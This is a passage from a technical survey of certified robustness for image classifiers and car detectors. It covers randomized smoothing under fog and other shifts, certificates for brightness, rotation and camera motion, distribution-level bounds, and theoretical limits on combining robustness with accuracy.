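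On ordinary images, they report certified accuracy. On shifted images, they report what they call empirical accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the vote is decisive and right, or if the vote is too close and an ordinary, unsmoothed classifier gets the image right. These are their figures for CIFAR-10, averaged over severities:

| Test images | Ordinary classifier | Denoised smoothing | Their system |
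|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.1% | 88.8% | 92.5% |
| Fog | 97.0% | 78.9% | 86.0% |
| Low contrast | 97.5% | 75.7% | 81.2% |
| All 15 corruptions | 93.4% | 84.9% | 89.1% |

Fog had almost no effect on the ordinary classifier, which was pretrained on web-scale data and then adapted to CIFAR-10. With denoised smoothing, performance fell by ten points in fog and thirteen at low contrast. The old weakness therefore persists with diffusion models and large classifiers.

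These figures also put a lower bound on how often a certificate protects a wrong answer. In fog, denoised smoothing was wrong on 21.1% of images. The ordinary classifier, which gave the answer when the vote was too close, was wrong on only 3.0% of all the foggy images. So at least 18% of the foggy images must have received a decisive vote for the wrong label, and therefore a valid certificate. The same calculation gives at least 9% on clean images. For Jeong and Shin's own system, it gives at least 11% in fog and 6% on clean images.

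A car that trusted every certified reading would also trust these confident errors. The denoiser may partly cause them. Jeong and Shin observe that it can make the same mistake so consistently that the wrong answer wins the vote, for example because of the image's background. They trained the denoiser to give varied results when it is wrong, so that more of its errors end in a close vote. In one comparison on clean images, this reduced the share of confident errors from 14.5% to 11.4%.

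Combining the smoothed vote with the ordinary classifier's scores gave the right answer on 95.0% of corrupted images, better than the ordinary classifier alone. This is a good use of smoothing, but the certificate doesn't cover the combined prediction.

Methods other than smoothing may behave differently. Sun and colleagues expected other kinds of certified model to be just as brittle under shift, but they didn't test any. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of networks trained for deterministic $\ell_\infty$ certificates, concludes that these networks generalise well to certain corruptions. One reason smoothed models do badly in fog is that they have to recognise images through heavy noise, which these networks don't have to do.

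Lipschitz networks are still affected by lost contrast. If fog halves the difference between two signs, the largest margin a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can have between them also halves, because the network can't amplify the difference. The main published results for LipNeXt, like those for dual smoothing and for denoised smoothing with worst-case noise training, come from ordinary test images, so they don't show how much certified accuracy today's best models would keep on a foggy road.

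## Can natural changes themselves be certified?

Pixel distance describes fog or a tilted camera poorly, but some natural changes can be described with a few numbers. A sign's rotation, for example, is a single angle, and a certificate can cover a whole range of angles no matter how many pixels change. Researchers have certified robustness to rotation, brightness, blur and small camera movements, mostly on small images or in simulation. Real weather has no such simple formula, so some researchers learn its effects from examples, and others bound the accuracy over a whole shifted distribution instead of certifying individual images.

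### Smoothing over brightness

Randomized smoothing needs only a small adjustment to handle semantic transformations, which are changes described by a few meaningful parameters. Let $T(x,\theta)$ be the image $x$ after a transformation with parameter $\theta$. For brightness, $T$ could multiply every pixel value by $2^\theta$, so that $\theta=1$ doubles the brightness and $\theta=-1$ halves it. The smoothed classifier draws random values of $\theta$ from a normal distribution, brightens or darkens the image by each one, and takes a vote as before.

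The usual proof still works if two changes in a row amount to one combined change:

$$T\big(T(x,\theta_1),\theta_2\big)=T(x,\theta_1+\theta_2).$$

Kumar and colleagues call this additive composability. If dusk has already darkened the image by $\theta$, the settings of its random copies form a cloud centred on $\theta$ instead of zero. The cloud moves as it does in ordinary smoothing, but along a line instead of through a space with 150,528 dimensions. The label can't change as long as $|\theta| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

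Suppose $\sigma=0.5$ and the network reads 90% of the random copies as a 50. The radius is again 0.64, but it now covers every brightness from 64% to 156% of the original. If typical pixel values are around 0.4, darkening a 224-by-224 photograph to 64% moves it by about 56 in Euclidean distance, whereas certificates for pixel changes rarely exceed 3. However, the proof covers only changes in overall brightness, so it gives no protection against a faint pattern of size 0.1 that an attacker adds to the image.

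Real cameras don't quite satisfy the composability equation, because darkening an image can't restore detail in areas that have already reached pure white. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem in their colour experiments by dividing each image by its largest value instead of cutting off values above 1.

### The gaps between angles

Rotating a digital image by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives a different image from rotating it by 30 degrees at once. The new pixels fall between the old ones, so the program blends neighbouring values, which blurs the picture slightly with each rotation.

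We can still certify a range of angles by combining a finite list of angles with ordinary pixel certificates:

1. Rotate the image to each angle on a fine grid.
2. Bound the interpolation error $M$, the largest pixel distance between the image at any angle in the range and the image at the nearest grid angle.
3. Certify the prediction at every grid angle against pixel changes of size $M$.
4. Check that all the grid angles give the same label.

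Every angle in the range is then inside one of the certified balls. The bound in step 2 has to hold for all the angles between grid points, so measuring a few of them isn't enough.

The amount of computation depends on how quickly the image changes as it is transformed. If a rotation of one degree changes a photograph by 20 in Euclidean distance, and the pixel certificates have a radius of 0.5, the grid angles can be at most 0.05 degrees apart. Covering 30 degrees in both directions then takes 1,200 angles. With 10,000 noisy copies for each angle, that's 12 million runs of the network. At the speed Lin and colleagues measured for ordinary smoothing, one image would take about four hours. The failure probabilities also add up over the 1,200 certificates, so each has to be much smaller than the usual 0.001.

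Frameworks such as DeformRS and TSS apply smoothing to rotations and other deformations. In 2021, TSS certified 30.4% of ImageNet test images against every rotation within 30 degrees. This was progress for large photographs, but it left most of the images uncertified.

### A car in front that turns

A planner needs the position of the car in front as well as its class. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) certifies detectors that combine a camera with a lidar against transformations that rotate the car in front or change its distance. Both sensors register the change at the same time.

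COMMIT adds Gaussian noise to the camera image and to the coordinates of the lidar points, with a separate standard deviation for each sensor. It then takes the median of each output over the noisy copies, as in the median smoothing described earlier for boxes. Write $M_x$ and $M_p$ for the interpolation errors in the image and in the point cloud, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_p$ for the two noise levels. At every angle in the range, the median confidence that a car is present is at least the lowest value that the quantile

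$$\underline q=\Phi\left(-\sqrt{\frac{M_x^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{M_p^2}{\sigma_p^2}}\right)$$

takes at any of the grid angles. If both errors are 0.1 and both noise levels are 0.25, then $\underline q$ is about 0.29. The certificate therefore uses the 29th percentile of the confidence scores in place of the median.

For the box, the same argument gives lower and upper limits on each coordinate. Huang and colleagues use these limits to compute a lower bound on the overlap with the true box, measured as the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. They require a confidence of at least 0.8 for detection and an overlap of at least 0.5 for location.

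They tested 62 scenes for each transformation in CARLA, a driving simulator. The grid had steps of 0.1 degrees for rotation and 0.01 metres for distance, with 1,000 noisy copies at each step and an overall confidence of 95%. These are the shares of scenes they certified, with detection first and location second:

| Detector | Sensors | Rotation within 10° | Rotation within 30° | Distance from 10 to 15 m |
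|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCs | camera and lidar | 89% / 100% | 50% / 53% | 61% / 48% |
| FocalsConv | camera and lidar | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| MonoCon | camera | 76% / 0% | 76% / 0% | 27% / 0% |
| SECOND | lidar | 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

For rotations within 30 degrees, Huang and colleagues highlight certified detection of the car in all the scenes and certified location in 53% of them. The first result comes from FocalsConv, which had no certified locations, and the second from CLOCs, which had certified detection in only half the scenes. The share of scenes where CLOCs has both guarantees could be anywhere from 3% to 50%, depending on how much the two sets of scenes overlap.

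Some of the certified rates of zero result more from a loose proof than from failures of the detector. Under actual rotations within 10 degrees, the smoothed FocalsConv located the car well enough in every scene, although the certified share was zero. For CLOCs within 30 degrees, the share was 98% under attack and 53% with a certificate. The rotation certificates for detecting the car were much tighter than those for locating it, and for CLOCs the certified detection rate equalled the rate under attack.

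The certificates also assume that, within a small enough step, the largest distortion occurs at the ends of the step. Huang and colleagues call this the fine partition assumption. They checked it empirically but didn't prove it for every scene. COMMIT also needs a renderer that can show the same scene with the car at any angle. A simulator has one, but a car on the road has only the current frame, so this kind of certificate is mainly useful for testing before deployment.

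### When the camera moves

Camera movement changes the appearance of nearby objects more than that of distant ones and can reveal hidden surfaces, so computing the new image requires knowing the shape of the scene. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (2023) applies smoothing to the camera's position and reports 81.7% certified accuracy for movements of up to 0.1 metres forwards or backwards. A car at 108 kilometres per hour covers that distance in about 3 milliseconds, a tenth of the time between frames at 30 frames per second.

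Programs that verify the network directly have worked with much smaller movements. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark called MetaRoom, in which small networks sort indoor objects into 20 classes from images of 32 by 56 pixels. The camera either moves along one axis or turns about another, with example ranges of 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees. The smoothing result covers a movement 10,000 times as large. These ranges come from only one benchmark, so they can't be used to compare the limits of the two methods, but they are far smaller than the movements of a camera on a moving vehicle.

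Flat scenes are easier because a formula called a homography gives the new position of every point on a flat surface when the camera moves relative to it. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) uses this formula to calculate pixel values directly from the camera's position and angle, with no simulator. Lipschitz optimisation then bounds the values between tested poses, using a limit on how fast they can change. The method ran up to 89% faster than earlier work and gave bounds up to 7% tighter.

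The paper reports that networks from the verification competition are systematically weak against changes of viewpoint, and that a classifier that recognises runways has practical vulnerabilities. Road signs are flat like runways, so they might also suit the method. But the method can only certify a network that is stable, and in May 2026 the paper still described robustness to camera motion as an open problem.

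### Learning the change from examples

Weather has no formula as simple as a homography. One way round this is to train a generator, a network $G(x,z)$ that takes a clear image $x$ and a short list of numbers $z$ and produces a changed image. One value of $z$ might give thin fog and another thick fog. Wong and Kolter proposed learning sets of perturbations in this way in 2020. The certificate then has to prove that

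$$f\big(G(x,z)\big)=y\quad\text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z\|\le r.$$

The space of possible $z$, called the latent space, may have only a few dimensions. A verification program can treat the generator and the classifier as one long network and check every $z$ in the ball.

Smoothing over $z$ is harder. The vote would need randomly changed copies of the clear image, but on a foggy day the car has only the foggy one. Adding more fog to that image would work if the generator satisfied the composability equation, but a trained generator isn't guaranteed to satisfy it exactly.

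Alexander Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, contains an uncertified and a certified version of this idea. The uncertified version is the road-sign training described earlier, which uses the generator to supply difficult training images. The certified version verifies the classifier and generator together, and the thesis tests it on MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

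One obstacle is that generators often use S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, while many verification programs are designed for ReLU units, which are piecewise linear. The thesis encloses the curve between straight lines, but the enclosed region may include outputs that the network can't produce. If the program finds an apparent attack, it checks whether the real network would produce it. If not, the program adds more line segments where the approximation was too loose and tries again.

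The proof covers only what the generator can produce. If the training images contained fog but no headlight glare, the certificate almost certainly does not cover glare. The generator can also change an image's correct label. If some $z$ turns a 30 into an 80, no accurate classifier can pass the test.

Even a good generator won't reproduce a real foggy photograph exactly. If the generated image is within a distance $e$ of the photograph, the proof extends to the photograph only when the classifier is also stable against pixel changes of size $e$ around the generated image. An error of two grey levels per value would be excellent for a generator, but on a 224-by-224 colour image it amounts to a distance of about 3, which few pixel certificates cover.

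An engineer could at least estimate how often the generator gets close enough, using pairs of photographs of the same scene in clear weather and in fog that were kept out of training. If the generator matched 95% of the foggy photographs to within $e$, the other 5% would count towards the fraction $\rho$ from the first section, the images that the guarantee doesn't cover. But the estimate would hold only for the kinds of fog in those pairs, and it's hard to collect pairs that differ only in the weather.

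### Bounding accuracy over a whole distribution

Some uses don't need a proof for each image. For example, a regulator might only require a system that reads signs to keep a certain accuracy in autumn. Kumar and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for images that change by different amounts. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$ of the original. This distance is the smallest average movement possible when each original image is matched with a shifted one, so a few images can move a long way if most hardly move.

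They apply one random change to each image and classify the result, with no vote. The theorem limits how much the expected accuracy can differ between the original distribution $P$ and a shifted one $Q$. For Gaussian smoothing,

$$\big|\,\mathrm{acc}_P-\mathrm{acc}_Q\,\big|\ \le\ \psi(\epsilon),\qquad \psi(\epsilon)=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right)-1.$$

(The paper writes $\psi$ with the error function, as $\mathrm{erf}(\epsilon/2\sqrt2\sigma)$, which is the same thing.)

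The proof compares an image with its shifted version, a distance $s$ apart. The random changes turn each image into a distribution of possible inputs, and the two distributions overlap by a share $1-\psi(s)$, so the chance of a correct answer can differ by at most $\psi(s)$. Averaged over all matched pairs, the loss in accuracy is therefore at most the average of $\psi(s)$. Because $\psi$ gets flatter as $s$ grows, that average is largest, for a given average distance, when all pairs are equally far apart. The average loss is therefore at most $\psi$ of the average distance.

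An average shift of half a standard deviation gives $2\,\Phi(0.25)-1$, or about 0.197. If the smoothed sign reader scores 90% on ordinary roads, its guaranteed accuracy is therefore about 70%. Moving half the images by a full standard deviation and leaving the rest alone gives the same average shift but costs at most 19.2 points, slightly less than the bound. The guarantee falls quickly as the shift grows:

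| Average shift | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| $0.1\,\sigma$ | 4 points |
| $0.25\,\sigma$ | 10 points |
| $0.5\,\sigma$ | 20 points |
| $1\,\sigma$ | 38 points |
| $2\,\sigma$ | 68 points |

Measuring distance by the settings of a transformation makes these shifts large enough to matter. With brightness as above and $\sigma=1$, an average shift of half a standard deviation allows the typical image to become 1.4 times as bright or as dark. The calculation is also fast. Kumar and colleagues certified a CIFAR-10 model with 100,000 samples in about 25 seconds, and each prediction after deployment takes only one run of the network. But the prediction is random, so the model may classify the same sign differently on different runs.

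Their colour result is stronger, because the guarantee doesn't weaken as the shift grows. They multiply the red, green and blue channels by separate factors and rescale the image so that its largest value is 1. With smoothing that keeps one colour channel at random, certified accuracy was 87.1% for a shift of any size. This works because rescaling a single channel cancels the factor the shift applied to it. For hue, they rotate the colours by a random angle so that every starting hue is equally likely, which again gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the shift.

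These models are stable because they ignore the information that changes. That's sensible for recognising a horse, but colour can carry meaning on a road. In much of Europe, a red ring marks a maximum speed and a blue disc a minimum speed. A model that ignored hue would have to tell the two signs apart by other cues. Ignoring what changes doesn't work for fog, because fog weakens the contrast needed to read the sign. Kumar and colleagues name weather as a subject for future work.

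### Nothing follows without an assumption

Kumar and colleagues assume in their theorem that every image keeps its correct label when the distribution shifts. They build this assumption into the distance by making it infinite between examples with different labels. It would be better to check such assumptions with data from the new setting. Unlabelled photographs are cheap, so can we use them to estimate how accurate a model will be there?

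The best-known answer is the domain adaptation inequality. It bounds the error of a model $f$ on the new distribution $Q$:

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(f)\ \le\ \mathrm{err}_P(f)+D+\lambda.$$

Any two models from the class we are considering disagree on some fraction of inputs from $P$ and some fraction of inputs from $Q$. Here $D$ is the largest gap between these two fractions for any pair of models, and it doesn't depend on the labels. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest combined error on $P$ and $Q$ that any single model in the class achieves.

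The inequality follows from comparing $f$ with $h$, the model that achieves $\lambda$. On the new distribution, $f$ can be wrong only where $h$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most $D$ more often on the new distribution than on the old one, and on the old one they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding up these errors gives the bound. If the error of $f$ on the old distribution is 5%, $D$ is 10% and $\lambda$ is 2%, its error on the new distribution is at most 17%.

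But $\lambda$ depends on the correct labels abroad, which we don't have. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, describe this term as possibly "as hard as learning itself". $D$ can also make the bound useless. Deep networks can easily tell a foggy image from a clear one, so a large class of them may contain two models that agree on every clear image and disagree on every foggy one, in which case $D$ is 100%.

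Even a better inequality would still need an assumption. Suppose two foreign countries have identical roadside photographs, but the model reads every sign correctly in one and misreads every sign in the other. Any guarantee we calculate from labelled images at home and unlabelled photographs abroad must be the same for both countries. Since it has to hold in the second, it can only guarantee an accuracy of zero. The second country is absurd, but we can't rule it out from the photographs alone.

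The covariate shift assumption, that each image has the same correct label everywhere, isn't always enough. If the new country's signs look like nothing in the training data, the training labels don't determine what those signs mean. One also needs the new images to overlap with the old ones, or a rule about how labels carry over from familiar images to unfamiliar ones. Kumar and colleagues' theorem contains such a rule.

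### One bound for attacks and shifts?

Gokavarapu and colleagues propose to unify verification and distribution shift. Their main inequality is

$$\mathrm{risk}_Q(f)\ \le\ \mathrm{risk}_P(f)+\rho\,L_\ell\,L_f,$$

where risk is the average loss, $\rho$ is now the largest Wasserstein distance allowed between the two sets of images, $L_f$ is the Lipschitz constant of the network and $L_\ell$ is that of the loss. A verification program or a Lipschitz architecture supplies $L_f$, which would then serve both for certificates against attack and for a bound under shift.

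The theorem is false as stated. A sign reader that outputs 50 for every image has $L_f=0$, because its output never changes. Suppose 99% of the signs in the original distribution are 50s and 1% are 80s, while on a new road half are 80s. Each image still has the same correct label, as the theorem requires. The inequality limits the error on the new road to at most 1%, but the actual error is 50%.

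The proof mistakenly uses the first image's distribution of labels when it compares the average loss at two images, although the second image may have different labels. The bound can be repaired by requiring each image to keep its label as it moves, as Kumar and colleagues do, or by adding a term for how quickly the correct label changes between images.

A repaired bound would still be weak for ordinary weather. Accuracy jumps between right and wrong, so it has no useful Lipschitz constant, and we need a gradual loss instead. This loss is 0 when the correct label leads by at least 0.7, 1 when it doesn't lead at all, and changes steadily in between. For a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the loss can rise by about 2 for each unit of pixel distance. An average shift of 0.1 therefore lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 20 percentage points. A shift of 0.5 leaves no guarantee at all, and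 brightening every pixel value by 0.1 is a shift of 39.

The engineer also has to set the radius $\rho$. Gokavarapu and colleagues let the engineer either choose it or estimate it from data with a stated confidence. But the number of samples needed to estimate a Wasserstein distance can grow exponentially with the dimension, which makes estimation infeasible for raw images unless they have some simpler structure. If the engineer chooses the radius instead, nobody knows whether the new road is within it.

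### Blur and an attack together

The most direct evidence on joint certificates comes from Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026). They verify networks against motion blur combined with a separate change to every pixel. Blur replaces each pixel by a weighted sum of its neighbours, and a small grid of weights, called a kernel, describes it. For a fixed photograph $x$, the changed image is

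$$x'=x+\sum_{i,j}z_{ij}\,(x*U_{ij})+r,\qquad |r_k|\le 0.04.$$

Here $x*U_{ij}$ is the photograph shifted by a few pixels, $z_{ij}$ is the weight of that shifted copy, and $r$ is the change to individual pixel values. The formula is linear in $z$ and $r$, so it can become an extra layer at the front of the network. An existing verification program then checks every allowed combination of weights and pixel changes.

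The proof covers every pattern $r$ within the limit of 0.04, about ten grey levels, including the one an attacker would choose, although Duong and colleagues describe $r$ as noise. It therefore certifies robustness to a natural transformation and an $\ell_\infty$ attack at the same time.

These are the results for horizontal blur on 300 cases, with one of the three verification programs they used and a limit of 30 seconds per case:

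| Allowed change | Proved stable | Attack found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of the sharp image and one standard blur | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Blur with independently varying weights | 135 | 120 | 45 |
| The same, plus changes to half the pixels | 75 | 163 | 62 |
| The same, plus changes to all pixels | 50 | 206 | 44 |

With the same set of blurs, adding the pixel attack reduced the share of cases proved stable from 45% to 17%. Faster computers wouldn't help much, because these networks are fragile when both changes happen together. The program found actual attacks in 206 cases, so even if every undecided case turned out to be stable, the share would be only 31%.

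When the blur could take any direction from horizontal to 30 degrees, the program proved 98 of 270 cases (36%) for blur alone and 51 (19%) for blur combined with the pixel attack.

The 17% covers only cases that start from images the network classifies correctly, according to the supplement to *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, so it isn't a certified accuracy. If a network were right on 80% of sharp images and 17% of those were stable, its certified accuracy would be about 13%. The five sets of networks were small, with at most 3.8 million parameters and images of no more than 9,408 values. Most weren't specifically trained for robustness, and an attack of 0.04 is fairly strong, so better networks might do considerably better. The paper compares verification programs only with each other, not with smoothing.

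The blur weights don't have to add up to 1, so the set of blurs also includes changes that brighten or darken the whole picture, which motion alone doesn't do. Some of the attacks may depend on these brightness changes. The pixel change comes after the blur, which suits sensor noise or an attacker who alters the digital image. It doesn't suit a pattern on the sign itself, which would be blurred along with the sign. The blur weights would then multiply the attack, so the extra layer would no longer be linear.

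COMMIT could in principle give joint certificates too. It already proves stability against pixel changes of size $M_x$ to fill the gaps between angles. If an attacker adds a change of $\ell_2$ size $a$ to the camera image, every attacked image is within $M_x+a$ of a grid image, so replacing $M_x$ with $M_x+a$ in the formula is enough. In the earlier example, an attack of size 0.1 would lower the relevant percentile from the 29th to the 19th. Huang and colleagues don't report results for such attacks, although their existing samples might be enough to calculate them.

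## Why is it hard to have both guarantees at once?

Duong and colleagues could prove only 17% of their cases stable under blur and a pixel attack together, and several theorems suggest that such low figures are unavoidable. Nearly all of these theorems are about attacks alone, but they also limit the joint guarantee. The ambiguity set normally includes the training distribution $P$, so the guaranteed accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack on $P$. However, each theorem has assumptions, and a limit on one method of computing certificates may not apply to another.

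### Accuracy against robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) describes a simple classification task in which no model can be both very accurate and very robust. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p=0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is tiny.

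With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean 0.03 on the correct side of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move that mean to 0.03 on the wrong side, and the average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The same attack can't flip the sign of $x_1$, because that would take a change of 1.

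A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is therefore right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with ordinary accuracy $1-\delta$ has accuracy under attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta = 19\,\delta .$$

An accuracy of 96% limits accuracy under attack to 76%, and an accuracy of 99% limits it to 19%.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs that look the same but have different labels. Suppose $x_1$ is positive and the weak features indicate the negative class. This describes the 5% of ordinary negatives whose $x_1$ is misleading, and also 95% of positives after an attack. A classifier that gets the ordinary examples right must get the attacked ones wrong, so each point of accuracy above 95% lowers accuracy under attack by 19 points. More training data wouldn't help, since the argument holds even for a classifier built with perfect knowledge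 of the distribution.

In this task, however, a classifier can reach 95% accuracy under attack by giving up only about five points of ordinary accuracy. Real models lose far more. The best CIFAR-10 model of 2024, described below, had 93.7% ordinary accuracy and 73.7% under attack. The toy task could explain a ceiling of 74% only if the features out of the attacker's reach predicted the label just 74% of the time. Nobody has measured the equivalent of $p$ for photographs, so the theorem shows that a trade-off can exist but not how large it is for road signs.

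### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that the trade-off comes from the training methods. They measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between training images with different labels, and compared it with the usual size of attack:

| Data set | Usual attack | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
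| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

(For the last two, they first set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images.)

If every pair of classes is at least $2r$ apart, assigning each input to the nearest class gives a perfect robust classifier. A genuine image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other, so after an attack smaller than $r$ it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the rest. The CIFAR-10 figure gives $r=0.106$, or 27 grey levels, more than three times the size of the usual attack.

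This proof needs the distance to every possible image of a class, and a data set contains only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution, but they expect close pairs to be rare. I think the measurements are weaker evidence than that suggests, because random examples in high dimensions are nearly always far apart. For example, the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues has 10,000 weak features. In a sample of tens of thousands of examples, any two would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, while the attack changes each feature by at most 0.06. The sample would pass the same test, even though no classifier can exceed 95% accuracy under attack.

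In Yang and colleagues' experiments, three training methods produced networks whose outputs changed slowly around each image, as their theory requires, but the networks did much better on training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods and improved accuracy with and without attacks. So at least part of the loss in accuracy comes from poor generalisation, which better training or more data might fix.

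### How much more data does robustness need?

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a task where a robust classifier exists but takes more data to learn than an accurate one. Each class is a Gaussian cloud, one centred on an unknown point $\theta$ and the other on $-\theta$. A simple learner flips the sign of the negative examples, averages all the examples, and uses the average as its weights.

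Suppose there are 10,000 features, every entry of $\theta$ is 1 or −1, and the noise in each feature has standard deviation 5. One training example is enough for over 99.9% ordinary accuracy. The weights are mostly noise, but their errors largely cancel when the classifier adds up 10,000 features. The margin in favor of the correct class averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600.

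An attacker can stop the errors from cancelling. Changing every feature by 0.5, each in the worst direction, lowers the score by half the sum of the absolute weights:

| Training examples | Average absolute weight | Score lost to the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 20,000 | almost 0% |
| 4 | 2.2 | 10,800 | about 30% |
| 16 | 1.3 | 6,500 | over 99.9% |

Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow with the dimension $d$ so that one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. They show that robustness to an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ then takes about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, and that no learning algorithm can reduce this by more than a factor of about $\log d$. If images behaved like this model, robustness to the same attack would require about seven times as many examples for ImageNet as for CIFAR-10, because an ImageNet photograph has 49 times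 as many values.

Robustness may not always require more data. In a second model, every feature is 1 or −1, and rounding each value to the nearer of the two erases any attack smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. Adding a similar rounding layer greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The amount of data needed thus depends partly on what the designer already knows about the images.

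This is also the only theorem here that directly covers distribution shift. Its lower bound uses the same perturbation for every test image in a class, so it also applies when there is no attacker and a shift moves the centre of each class by up to $\varepsilon$.

If a shift moves the class centre by $\varepsilon$ and an attacker moves each image by another $\varepsilon$, the two add up to $2\varepsilon$. As long as that total is within the range of the theorem, the classifier needs about four times as many examples as it would for either the shift or the attack alone. In this model, achieving both goals requires more data, but the goals don't conflict. However, the shift has to be small in every feature, which rules out fog.

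### Smoothing in high dimensions

The theorems about randomized smoothing concern certificates against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which can change every value in the image by a small amount. If an attack changes each of $d$ values by $t$, its $\ell_2$ size is $t\sqrt d$, so an $\ell_2$ certificate of radius $R$ covers $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size up to $R/\sqrt d$. For a 224-by-224 colour image, $\sqrt d$ is about 388, so the speed-limit reader's certificate of 0.64 covers changes of less than half a grey level per value. Covering changes of eight grey levels would require an $\ell_2$ radius of about 12.

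Gaussian noise suits $\ell_2$ attacks, but *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that no other kind of noise does better against $\ell_\infty$ attacks if it is independent and identically distributed across the values in the image. A smoothing certificate has to hold for any base classifier with the same vote, including one that only adds up all $d$ values in the image and compares the total with a threshold. Noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each value gives that total a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt d$, while an attacker who adds $t$ to every value shifts it by $td$. A shift of a few standard deviations is enough to change the result, so $t$ only has to be a few times $\sigma/\sqrt d$.

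When the winning label has 99% of the votes and the runner-up has 1%, the bound limits the certified radius to $7.1\,\sigma/\sqrt d$. Gaussian noise already certifies a radius of $2.3\,\sigma/\sqrt d$, so a better choice of noise could increase the radius by a factor of about three at most.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to noise that is correlated between pixels. For a fixed $\ell_\infty$ radius, the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to $d$ in 99% of the pixel values. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) also allows a different noise distribution for each image, but its limit on the radius still shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$.

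These limits affect natural changes too. Brightening a photograph by a fixed amount has the same $\ell_\infty$ size at any resolution, but its $\ell_2$ size grows with $\sqrt d$. Yang and colleagues prove that the certifiable $\ell_2$ radius doesn't grow with dimension under their conditions, so the gap between such changes and what pixel smoothing can certify widens as camera resolution increases.

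The theorems cover only certificates that use nothing but the vote, so they don't apply to Lipschitz networks and verification programs, which use the network's internals. Yang and colleagues suggest collecting more information about the base classifier, and cite an existing algorithm that does this but is 100 times slower. They also point out that their proof covers two classes, so a method that used the structure of many classes might not be bound by it.

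The conditions are also stricter than a sign reader needs. The $\ell_\infty$ version of Yang and colleagues' theorem requires that two images remain distinguishable after smoothing even if they differ in only one value, which is 0 in one image and 1 in the other. Speed-limit signs differ in hundreds of pixels. The two in the first section differ in 500, which leaves room for an $\ell_2$ radius of 19 and therefore an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.05, or 13 grey levels.

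Smoothing could in principle certify that, since noise averages out over 500 pixels. But the classifier would have to find and read the sign through noise several times stronger than the picture, which no current network can do.

### Too much robustness

A certificate can also cover too much. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies changes that alter what an image shows but not the model's answer. If a 3 becomes a 5 within the certified ball, the certificate guarantees that the model will still answer 3.

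Researchers tested an MNIST model with a valid proof of at least 87% accuracy against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel value. For each image, a program found the nearest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within that limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. The program's alterations succeeded 37% of the time, and the handmade ones 88%.

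The model kept the original label on 96% of the program's images. Its labels matched the people's on only 63% of those images, and on 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes that no change within the limit affects the true label.

Robust training made this problem worse even at smaller radii. On images that the program had successfully altered by up to 0.3 per value, an ordinary network's labels matched people's 33% of the time, while an adversarially trained network's never did.

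Such a model can still score well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that are predictive in the data set but not in general. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and small changes to each pixel barely change that number. The digits are centred and cleaned up, so the test set contains few images that would expose the mistake. A model's certificates can therefore depend partly on a regularity that disappears in the real world. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but networks trained against large attacks still did worse than an undefended one.

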